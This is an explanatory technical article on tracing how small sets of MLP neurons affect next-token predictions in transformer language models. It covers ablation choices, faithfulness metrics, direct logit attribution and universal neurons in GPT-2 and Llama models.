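# Tracing how small sets of neurons affect next-token predictions in transformer language models

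## What a neuron is and how it reaches the next-token prediction

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and nearly all other large language models are transformers. Each model contains hundreds of thousands to millions of units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number at each token of the text. Neuron tracing is the attempt to find which of those numbers account for a particular prediction, and through what path in the network they affect it.

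In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Getting to Austin takes an intermediate step, Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. They traced the answer to 257 neurons, picked out 23 with informative descriptions, and found that two of those were associated with Texas. If these two neurons explain the intermediate step, weakening them should make the model name the capital of some other state, and it did. Across 50 questions of this kind, rescaling one other neuron flipped the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of cases, so people can also use what they learn from tracing to change the model's output. Tracing appeals to people who oversee AI systems mostly because it can reveal unwritten steps like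 this one, since a model's visible text need not contain the reasoning that produced it.

### From text to probabilities

The forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction, starts by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a table called the embedding matrix. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each token position then has one running vector, and every later part of the model adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for this running sum in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

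The additions come from a stack of layers. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward network"). With r as the residual stream at one position, a layer does this:

r ← r + Attention(normalised r, here and at all earlier positions)

r ← r + MLP(normalised r, here only)

An attention block contains several parallel heads. For the current position, each head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to 1. It multiplies each position's vector by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the current position's stream. Information moves between token positions only through attention, and only from earlier positions to later ones.

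"Normalised" refers to a rescaling before each block. In the common version, RMSNorm, the model divides r by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The same thing happens once more after the last layer. The model then multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one raw score per candidate token, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities:

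P(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary

Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the softmax denominator and leaves only exp(logit difference). A given logit difference between two tokens therefore always corresponds to the same odds between them, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

### Inside the MLP block

In the plain form, an MLP block multiplies its normalised input x by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function f to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out constant terms, which many recent models lack anyway:

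MLP(x) = f(x W_in) W_out

A neuron is one coordinate of the middle vector, after f and before W_out. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Write kᵢ for column i of W_in and vᵢ for row i of W_out, and the same equation becomes

aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

This is only matrix multiplication written out row by row, but neuron tracing depends on it. Training fixes the output vector vᵢ, and the prompt affects only the activation aᵢ, so a neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) interprets kᵢ as a memory key that the input matches to some degree and vᵢ as the value stored with it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole forward pass in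 these terms.

Current models mostly use a gated form, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed. Its best-known version, SwiGLU, is standard in many open models; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Google's Gemma models use a close relative, GeGLU. Each neuron now has a second input vector, the gate gᵢ:

aᵢ = Swish(x · gᵢ) × (x · kᵢ), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

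Swish is near zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is strongly positive, so the gate largely controls whether the neuron is active. The sum over neurons is the same as before, but a gated neuron's activation can be negative, whereas the older ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero. When x · gᵢ is large and positive, the activation has the same sign as x · kᵢ. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that one neuron may therefore add its output vector in some contexts and subtract it in others. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count every gated neuron as two units, one per sign.

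Many large models also split the MLP block into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. Neurons in the unused experts contribute nothing at that token.

### One neuron, worked through

Take the prompt "For breakfast she peeled", where " an" (as in orange) competes with " a" (as in banana). Suppose some neuron has an activation of 2.0 at the last position. To find out how far its output vector favours " an", subtract the unembedding column for " a" from the column for " an", with the learned constants of the final normalisation folded in, and take the dot product of the result with the output vector. Say this gives 0.9. Say also that the root mean square in the final normalisation is 1.5. The neuron's contribution to the logit difference is then

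2.0 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 1.2

Since exp(1.2) is about 3.3, the neuron multiplies the odds of " an" over " a" by about 3.3. If the odds would otherwise have been even, " an" now gets 77% of the two tokens' combined probability. If the odds would have been 1 to 20, they become roughly 1 to 6, and " a" remains much more likely. An activation of −2.0, which is possible in a gated block, would divide the odds by 3.3.

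The divisor depends on the complete final vector, including this neuron's own share, so removing the neuron would shift the 1.5 slightly. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) deal with this by holding the divisor at its value from the actual run. The logits are then an exact sum of separate contributions from the token embedding, the attention heads and the neurons at the final position.

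Some of the newest models complicate that sum because they replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, usually up to four. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations for the usual version of these "hyper-connections", in which a block takes in one weighted mixture of the streams and each stream receives its own scaled copy of the block's output. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a current family of models that uses this design. The sum over neurons still holds within a block, but between the block and the logits, a neuron's vector passes through mixing weights that can depend on the input. An exact sum requires freezing those weights too. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) cautions that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly to these models.

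### Direct and total effect

The 1.2 logits in the example go straight down the residual stream to the unembedding. But every later block also takes the stream as its input, so the neuron's vector can change what those blocks add. McGrath and colleagues separate the two routes with definitions from causal inference. Fix a prompt and an output measure Y, such as the logit difference, and change the neuron's activation from its actual value to some other value a′:

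Total effect = Y(activation set to a′, everything after it recomputed) − Y(original run)

Direct effect = Y(activation set to a′, all other units held at their original values) − Y(original run)

Suppose the toy neuron's activation goes from 2.0 to 0, which has a direct effect of −1.2 on the logit difference. A second neuron, two layers later, is active only when the first has written its vector, and it contributes −0.5 to the logit difference. Setting the first neuron to zero also removes this −0.5, so the total effect is only −0.7. If the later neuron reinforced the first instead, the total effect would be larger in magnitude than the direct effect. A neuron whose output vector has no component along the " an" minus " a" direction has a direct effect of zero, but it may still have a large effect through later blocks.

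The direct effect takes little compute, as the toy arithmetic suggests. The total effect takes more, because measuring it requires an intervention such as activation patching, which swaps in the activation from another prompt and reruns the rest of the model. McGrath and colleagues compared the two effects for whole layers (not single neurons) in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts, and found that they correlated poorly except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct ones. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a neuron's direct effect and its indirect effect through later blocks can have opposite signs and nearly cancel. A small error in estimating either can then make an important neuron look irrelevant.

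### Why position matters, and how large the search is

Only the vector at the final position goes through the unembedding to produce the next-token prediction. A neuron at any earlier position has no direct effect on that prediction, because an attention head in a later layer must first move its contribution to the final position. Kramár and colleagues found that the median node in one of their tests had a direct effect of exactly zero.

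A "node" here is one neuron at one token position, so the same neuron at two positions counts as two nodes, as in Arora and colleagues' work. The neuron has the same weights at both positions but receives different inputs, so it might be strongly active on "Dallas" and close to zero on the question mark. The two nodes also reach the output by different paths. Merging them would lose the information about where in the prompt the neuron affected the prediction.

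Studying individual neurons means there are a very large number of candidates to test. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes, or about 2.6 million neurons at each position. Measuring each node's total effect by brute force takes a separate forward pass. At a thousand passes per second, one prompt would take a month of computing, and most studies average over many prompts.

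### Why single coordinates can mean something

It is not obvious that one coordinate of a hidden layer is a sensible thing to single out. In many parts of a network it would be arbitrary. Ferrando and colleagues give the standard argument. Imagine a network that multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂, with nothing in between. Rotate the middle vector by any rotation O and undo the rotation in the next matrix:

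x W₁ O O⁻¹ W₂ = x W₁ W₂

The output is identical although the coordinates in the middle are now quite different, so the original coordinates had no special claim to meaning.

An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. If the middle vector is (3, −3), applying ReLU gives (3, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get about (4.24, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back returns (3, −3). The results differ because ReLU acts along particular axes, so the choice of axes matters. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and the neurons of an MLP block form one.

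No elementwise function of this kind acts on the residual stream, so in theory its coordinates are arbitrary. In real models, however, they are partly special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each dimension.

Arora and colleagues looked for the units responsible for subject-verb agreement (whether "The parents" leads to "are" or "is") in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used neurons as when they used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which are one matrix multiplication later. They suspect that the neurons' privileged basis is the reason. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour.

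A privileged basis does not guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. Each active feature then looks a little like several others, but this interference does little harm when few features are active at once. The researchers trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were active most of the time, but began to store more than two when they were rare.

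Shabalin and Piotrowski's results on Gemma 3 4B suggest that much of the field went somewhat too far in rejecting neurons as the unit of analysis in favor of learned features, which are directions that an auxiliary network learns from the model's activations. Across a neuron's full range of activation, the texts that activate it are a mixture, and learned features are noticeably easier to interpret. At the top of the range, neurons score about as well as features. That helps tracing to the extent that the neurons behind a prediction are strongly active on it, which is not always the case. For example, a neuron with an activation of only 0.5 contributes the same 1.2 logits as the toy neuron if its output vector projects 3.6 onto the " an" minus " a" direction.

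## Choosing the prediction, the comparison and the score

The toy neuron raises the logit of " an" by 1.2 relative to " a", but it might not change it relative to " the". Before looking at any neuron, a researcher has to decide which number represents the prediction, what to compare the prompt with, what value to give an ablated neuron, and how to score a set of neurons. Each of these choices can change which neurons appear to matter.

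### The output measure

Most studies measure a prediction by its logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it most when measures disagree. One reason is that direct contributions to it simply add up, which is not true of probabilities. Suppose the toy neuron's 1.2 goes entirely into the logit of " an" and every other logit stays the same. The effect on the other measures depends on how likely " an" already was:

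| Probability of " an" before | After | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | +10 points | +1.09 | +1.2 |
| 50% | 77% | +27 points | +0.43 | +1.2 |
| 95% | 98% | +3 points | +0.04 | +1.2 |

Log probability barely increases once the model is confident, so a neuron that reinforces an already likely answer scores close to zero. Log probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens, so a neuron that only lowers the logits of " her" and " some" raises the log probability of " an".

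Plain probability also cannot fall below zero, so it can fail to reveal components that push against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier work had found two attention heads that push against the correct name. Zhang and Nanda altered the prompt, restored one head at a time to its original output, and flagged any head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. They flagged both heads when they measured the effect by logit difference, but only one when they used probability. The altered prompt had already cut the correct name's probability to 0.03, so a head could lower it by at most 0.03, barely more than the 0.027 drop needed to be flagged.

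A logit difference cancels out anything that raises both tokens' logits equally, including whatever makes the model expect an article after "peeled". It can therefore help explain why " an" beat " a", but not why an article came next. A logit difference can also grow because the other token's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a change that only damages the model can look like an improvement, since an altered prompt often gives the wrong answer a high logit, and damage lowers it. Checking the two logits separately shows when this has happened.

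Sometimes the answer has no natural rival. For the question about the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits. Neurons that support the leading candidates raise this sum, but raw logits have no fixed zero point, so adding 1 to every logit raises the sum by 5 without changing any probabilities. If Austin and Houston are both in the top five, a neuron that raises one by two logits and lowers the other by two adds nothing to the sum, although it may well have decided the answer.

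Accuracy, the share of prompts the model gets right, is a poor measure of a single neuron's effect because most neurons never change whether an answer is right on their own. KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution has moved, so it suits cases where no particular token is of interest. Calculating several measures takes little compute compared with the forward pass, so there is little reason to report only one.

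### With a counterfactual prompt or without one

In the subject-verb agreement tests, each sentence has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". In a harder version, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", and its partner begins "The athletes". Arora and colleagues used 300 such pairs to find neurons for each of four sentence types and another 40 to test them.

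With a pair of prompts, a neuron's score depends on the difference between its activations on the two. A neuron whose activation is 2.0 on both prompts scores zero, however much it contributes to either verb. This removes neurons with a more general role, such as making the model expect a verb, and leaves those that respond differently to singular and plural.

The partner prompt determines what the search can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, replacing "The Colosseum is in" with a sentence about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while replacing it with an Italian translation shows where the model handles language. The choice can matter even within one task. In the sentence about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda first changed only the second "John" and found at most one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they changed the first "John"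 and "Mary" instead, nearly every variant of the method found all three.

A pair of prompts is possible when the behaviour fits a template, as in grammar, arithmetic and simple facts. The two prompts normally need the same number of tokens, so that positions line up, and the second needs a known answer. For broader behaviours, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a suitable partner may be difficult or impossible to construct, and that the choice is partly subjective. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that patching between the two prompts in a pair cannot reveal an activation that differs only from one pair to another, even if it is critical to the task.

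The alternative is to use only the original prompt and compare each activation with zero. The score then depends on the neuron's whole activation, such as 2.0, where a pair might have given 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2. The main advantage is that this works on any text, but the score again includes the general machinery. Arora and colleagues repeated their agreement tests this way and again needed far fewer neurons than other raw coordinates of the model. They ranked neurons without the partner sentences but still measured the logit difference between the two verbs, so they still needed to know the rival verb. The Dallas question used neither a partner prompt nor a rival answer, because it measured the sum of five logits.

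### What to put in a neuron's place

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, because the next matrix multiplication requires a number there. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on another prompt, either a random one or the counterfactual partner.

Suppose the toy neuron's activation is 2.0 on this prompt, 1.8 on the partner prompt and 1.5 on average over the dataset. Each unit of activation adds 0.6 logits, so zero ablation lowers the direct contribution by 1.2, mean ablation by 0.3 and resample ablation by 0.12. All three numbers are correct, but zero ablation removes the neuron's whole contribution, while mean and resample ablation remove only the part that varies between prompts.

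Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They tested this on tiny transformers compiled from short programs, so the true algorithm was known. In one of them, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three circuit-finding algorithms that used or approximated resample ablation scored imperfectly against an answer key based on zero ablation, but perfectly against one based on resample ablation.

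The methods also differ in how much they damage the model. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the attention neurons (coordinates inside attention heads) in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% when they set each neuron to its most common value, 49.7% with mean ablation, 48.0% with zero ablation, and between 17.9% and 27.0% with resampling. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text. Values from a partner prompt that differs in one word should reduce accuracy much less. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results because the values of most attention neurons are roughly symmetric around zero. The researchers left out MLP neurons because their values often are not, so the ranking may not carry over to them.

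Li and Janson argue that replacement values can mislead because they may do more than remove information. Changing an activation deletes information about the prompt, and the experiment is supposed to test the effect of that deletion. The change may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. If a neuron associated with Texas gets its value from a prompt about Ohio, later layers lose that neuron's signal for Texas and may receive one for Ohio, while other activations still point to Texas. That combination may never have occurred in training, and the model's output can get worse for reasons unrelated to the neuron's normal role.

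To separate deletion from spoofing, they trained a constant for each component to do as little damage as possible. A constant carries no information about the particular prompt, so the deletion is complete, and any extra damage from another value that is also independent of the prompt must be spoofing. On the task about John and Mary in GPT-2 small, the best constant for the median attention head or MLP block did 11.1% of the damage done by zero ablation, 17.7% of the damage done by resampling from a random prompt of the same kind, and 33.0% of the damage done by mean ablation. By this account, most of what the three standard methods measured was spoofing. The best constant does the least damage by construction, but the size of the gap is informative. The methods also ranked the components differently. The correlation with the ranking from counterfactual partners was 0.59 for zero ablation,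 about 0.83 for both mean ablation and random resampling, and 0.91 for the best constant.

Zhang and Nanda saw something similar inside the model when they added random noise to the embedding of a name, an older way of corrupting a prompt without writing a new one. The noise reduced the attention that the heads that copy the answer put on the correct name from 0.58 to 0.26, with 0.21 going to the wrong name. Restoring the heads that steer these copying heads recovered about half of the logit difference after noise, but all of it after a simple swap of names.

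The problem can get worse when researchers ablate nearly everything at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models with 410 million parameters or more, zeroing everything outside a circuit (71–95% of the connections) cut accuracy to below 0.4%, while circuits kept 14–68% under mean ablation. It also reports that circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs used to find them. This difference was statistically significant in every model with resample ablation and in none with mean ablation, so it was probably due to the ablation method rather than the circuits.

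No standard replacement value is safe in every case. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is arbitrary because nothing makes it a component's neutral state. This objection seems weaker for a gated MLP neuron that is inactive on most text than for one that is nearly always active. The mean can be a value the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is 0 on half the prompts and 4 on the rest has a mean of 2. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* acknowledges such objections but uses mean ablation because a stricter test proved much harder to pass. In that test, any value from the training text must be an acceptable substitute. Trained constants are awkward to use in a search because the best values depend on which other components are ablated. A reasonable default is to use the partner prompt's value when a good partner exists and the mean otherwise,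 and to check the result with a second method.

### Faithfulness and completeness

With these choices made, two ratios describe how well a circuit accounts for a prediction. Write m for the output measure, averaged over the test prompts:

Faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(everything ablated)]

Completeness = [m(circuit removed) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(everything ablated)]

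"Circuit alone" means that everything outside the circuit is ablated, and "circuit removed" means the reverse. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.3 with the circuit alone and 0.9 with the circuit removed. Then

Faithfulness = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80

Completeness = (0.9 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.4 / 3.5 = 0.11

The target is 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Lower completeness is better, despite the name, because *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the source of the agreement benchmark, measures it as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit.

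"Everything" here means every candidate node. If the candidates are MLP neurons, the attention heads still run in all four cases and may account for some of the remaining 0.5. The circuit then explains 80% of the 3.5 logits that depend on neurons. Some earlier work doesn't subtract the baseline, which would make the first score 3.3 / 4.0, or 0.83, and the second 0.23.

A circuit can do well on one ratio and badly on the other. If a model has two separate groups of neurons and either one is enough to produce the answer, a circuit containing only one group has a faithfulness near 1. Removing that group leaves the other in place, so completeness is also near 1 because the circuit is missing the second group. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out neurons that push against the answer. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.7 would score 1.2, which is no better a match to the model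 than 0.8.

A faithfulness score also depends on whether we average before or after taking the ratio. Suppose two prompts have a baseline of zero. The full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit has 3.2 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 3.5 / 4.1, or 0.85. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives (0.8 + 3.0) / 2 = 1.9. Miller and colleagues found this effect in a well-known circuit for the task about John and Mary, where some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit's published faithfulness was 87%, but it was above 100% or below 0% under other defensible settings. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the ablation method and order of averaging are reported with it.

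### One number for all circuit sizes

Faithfulness describes one circuit, but most methods rank all the nodes, and the ranking gives a circuit of any size. To compare rankings, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test for such methods, uses CPR (the integrated circuit performance ratio). This is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole model:

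CPR = ∫ Faithfulness(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

where p is the share of the model in the circuit. In practice it comes from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100%, joined by straight lines.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, identify two flaws that arise because faithfulness has no upper limit. Very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for poor ones at others, and circuits can score well by favouring the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does. A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1, but their own method tops the benchmark's leaderboard with an average of 5.6, and the runner-up has 1.95. Rewarding such circuits may be useful for finding what helps performance, but it is a strange way to judge an explanation of the model.

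The other flaw is that large circuits count too much towards the area. Half of the maximum area comes from circuits containing 50% to 100% of the model, which hardly simplify anything. Even a random order, with faithfulness near 0 up to the halfway point and then rising linearly to 1, scores 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25.

The benchmark's other score, CMD (the integrated circuit-model distance), addresses the first flaw by measuring the area between the curve and 1, so that overshooting counts as an error. It does not correct the weight on large circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining the full algorithm and CPR for finding what makes the model perform well. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to part of the scoring design, because a method that correctly ranks a harmful component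 near the top lowers faithfulness and gets a worse score.

Compactness, which *Matryoshka Attribution* introduced, changes both the measure and the scale. Let A(k) be the share of prompts on which a circuit of k nodes gives the correct token a higher logit than the partner prompt's token. Then

Compactness = ∫ A(k) d(log k) / (log k_max − log k_min)

A(k) cannot exceed 1, and on a logarithmic scale each tenfold increase in size counts equally:

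| Share of the model in the circuit | Weight in CPR | Weight in compactness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | 33% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 33% |
| 10% to 100% | 90% | 33% |

The difference is large for neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each token position, so the circuits of roughly 200 neurons that account for subject-verb agreement make up less than 0.05% of the model, which is below the smallest size in the table. The two scores can also favour different methods. Two methods that learned which components to keep at one fixed size did well on CPR but had lower compactness than a simple gradient score.

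Compactness has the same drawback as accuracy, because it counts a narrow preference for the correct answer as much as a strong one. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, and replacing all its activations with those from the partner prompt changes the difference to −4.0. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 on every prompt has a faithfulness of 4.1 / 8.0, or 0.51, but perfect answer accuracy.

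## Reading a neuron's direct effect from its output weights

Scoring neurons takes the least compute when it uses only their output weights and their activations from one forward pass, with no ablation or partner prompt. Each neuron's output vector is fixed, so the weights alone determine which tokens it can directly promote. The forward pass gives every neuron's activation on the prompt.

### From an output vector to a list of tokens

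The calculation that gave the toy neuron's 1.2 logits works for any token in the vocabulary. Let v be a neuron's output vector and uₜ the unembedding column for token t, prepared as before. Sorting all the tokens by v · uₜ gives a list, with the ones the neuron promotes at the top and the ones it suppresses at the bottom. On a particular prompt, with activation a and root mean square s in the final normalisation,

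contribution to the logit of t = a × (v · uₜ) / s

Researchers call this direct logit attribution. The toy neuron's dot products might be 0.7 for " an", 0.1 for " the" and −0.2 for " a". With an activation of 2.0 and s = 1.5, the contributions are +0.93, +0.13 and −0.27, and the gap between " an" and " a" is still 1.2.

A negative activation reverses the list, so the list for a gated neuron is of little use without the sign of its activation. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024, that promotes "when" if its activation is negative, as it is after "puts you on multiple webpages at", and suppresses "when" if its activation is positive.

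The method grew out of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to show which tokens the model would predict if it ended there. In 2022 Mor Geva and colleagues, who had earlier compared neurons to key-value memories, applied the unembedding to single output vectors. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) summarises the 2022 finding that an output vector can act as an update, making a small set of related tokens more probable.

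These lists are easy to over-interpret. Even a random vector has a top ten, and a person looking for a theme in ten tokens will often find one. Statistics on the whole list are a better guide, as the work on GPT-2 below shows.

### Holding the final normalisation fixed

The formula holds s at its value from the actual run, but removing a neuron changes s slightly, which rescales every other contribution. Suppose the full logit difference is 4.0, and removing the toy neuron lowers s from 1.5 to 1.47. The other contributions, which add up to 2.8, grow to 2.8 × 1.5 / 1.47 = 2.86. The logit difference therefore falls by 1.14 instead of the 1.2 given by the formula.

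Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). Over 1,000 sequences, they calculated each head's effect on the logit of the correct next token with s held fixed, then measured the effect again by subtracting the head's output and recalculating the normalisation. The two results differed by 49% of the average effect. The difference vanished, as it must, in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to run without normalisation.

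The 49% error probably overstates the problem for neurons. A whole head usually adds a much larger vector than one neuron does, so it moves s further. A single token's logit is also more sensitive to rescaling than a logit difference, which cancels whatever the two tokens have in common. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. They found no significant difference between the neurons' effects on the model's loss with the normalisation frozen and with it recalculated. A few unusual neurons, which change the model's confidence through the normalisation, were clear exceptions.

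### Why late layers are the safest to read

McGrath and colleagues' comparison of whole layers suggested that direct effects are a good guide to total effects only late in the model. A neuron in layer 5 of 32 can influence what the next 27 layers add, while a neuron in the last MLP block has no later blocks to act through.

Early neurons also tend to have output vectors that do not correspond to next tokens. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) applied the logit lens to models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Through roughly the first half of the layers, the intermediate prediction barely got closer to the final one. Lad et al. suggest that these layers build features of the text, such as which entity a phrase refers to, and that the second half converts them into candidate tokens.

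*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes an early neuron, in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium, whose token list would not show its main effect. When the neuron is active, a head in layer 5 attends more to the first token of the text. For the median head, the vector copied from that token is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so the neuron partly switches the layer-5 head off. This can change the prediction a great deal without directly favouring any token.

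Depth is harder to define in looped models, which run the same layers several times. Each neuron has one output vector but a separate activation on each pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that the uncertainty of the intermediate prediction changes within each pass much as it does across the layers of an ordinary model, and does not meaningfully decline from one pass to the next. A neuron near the end of the loop can therefore look like a late neuron on the first pass, even though most of the computation is still to come.

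### Neurons that promote, suppress or divide the vocabulary

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models that differ only in their random starting weights develop the same neurons. They recorded activations in five such copies of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. As a baseline, they repeated this after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other copies, which destroys any special role for individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

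Between 1% and 5% of neurons passed, with 1,253 of 98,304 in GPT-2 medium and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary, but the neurons above it stand out in other ways. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each respond to one specific thing. In the later layers, almost all of them also have a recognisable pattern of effects on the vocabulary.

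- **Prediction neurons** raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One example promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
- **Suppression neurons** lower the logits of such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening bracket.
- **Partition neurons** split the vocabulary in two. One of them promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that do not.

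Three statistics of the neuron's effects across the vocabulary are enough to find these patterns automatically. Variance measures how far the effects spread around their mean. Skew is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is positive if the extreme values are mostly high. Kurtosis uses the fourth power instead, so a few extreme values dominate it. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Simplified neurons show how the statistics separate the groups:

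| Simplified neuron | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: +1 for 1% of tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | +9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression: −1 for 1% of tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition: +0.5 for half the tokens, −0.5 for the rest | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the model, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

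Surprisingly, suppression neurons that make years less likely are active much more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that the model combines many imperfect neurons that promote or suppress the same tokens into one calibrated estimate. If so, a trace of a correct prediction should routinely show large negative contributions, which need not mean that part of the model favored another answer.

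Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and most neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next. They also report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's output far more than zeroing all the others. This is hard to accept without replication, because the others make up about 94% of the MLP neurons. The effect was strongest for universal neurons in the first layer, where a token list is least likely to explain the effect.

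### Value neurons and query neurons

A token list describes what a neuron tends to do. To rank neurons on a specific prompt, Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, ask how much each one raises the log probability of the answer at the moment its block adds to the stream. Let r be the residual stream just before the MLP block's addition:

score = log P(answer, from r + a × v) − log P(answer, from r)

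Both probabilities come from applying the unembedding at that layer, so the score compares the logit lens's output with and without the neuron. Unlike a raw logit, it depends on the other tokens' logits and on what the residual stream already contains.

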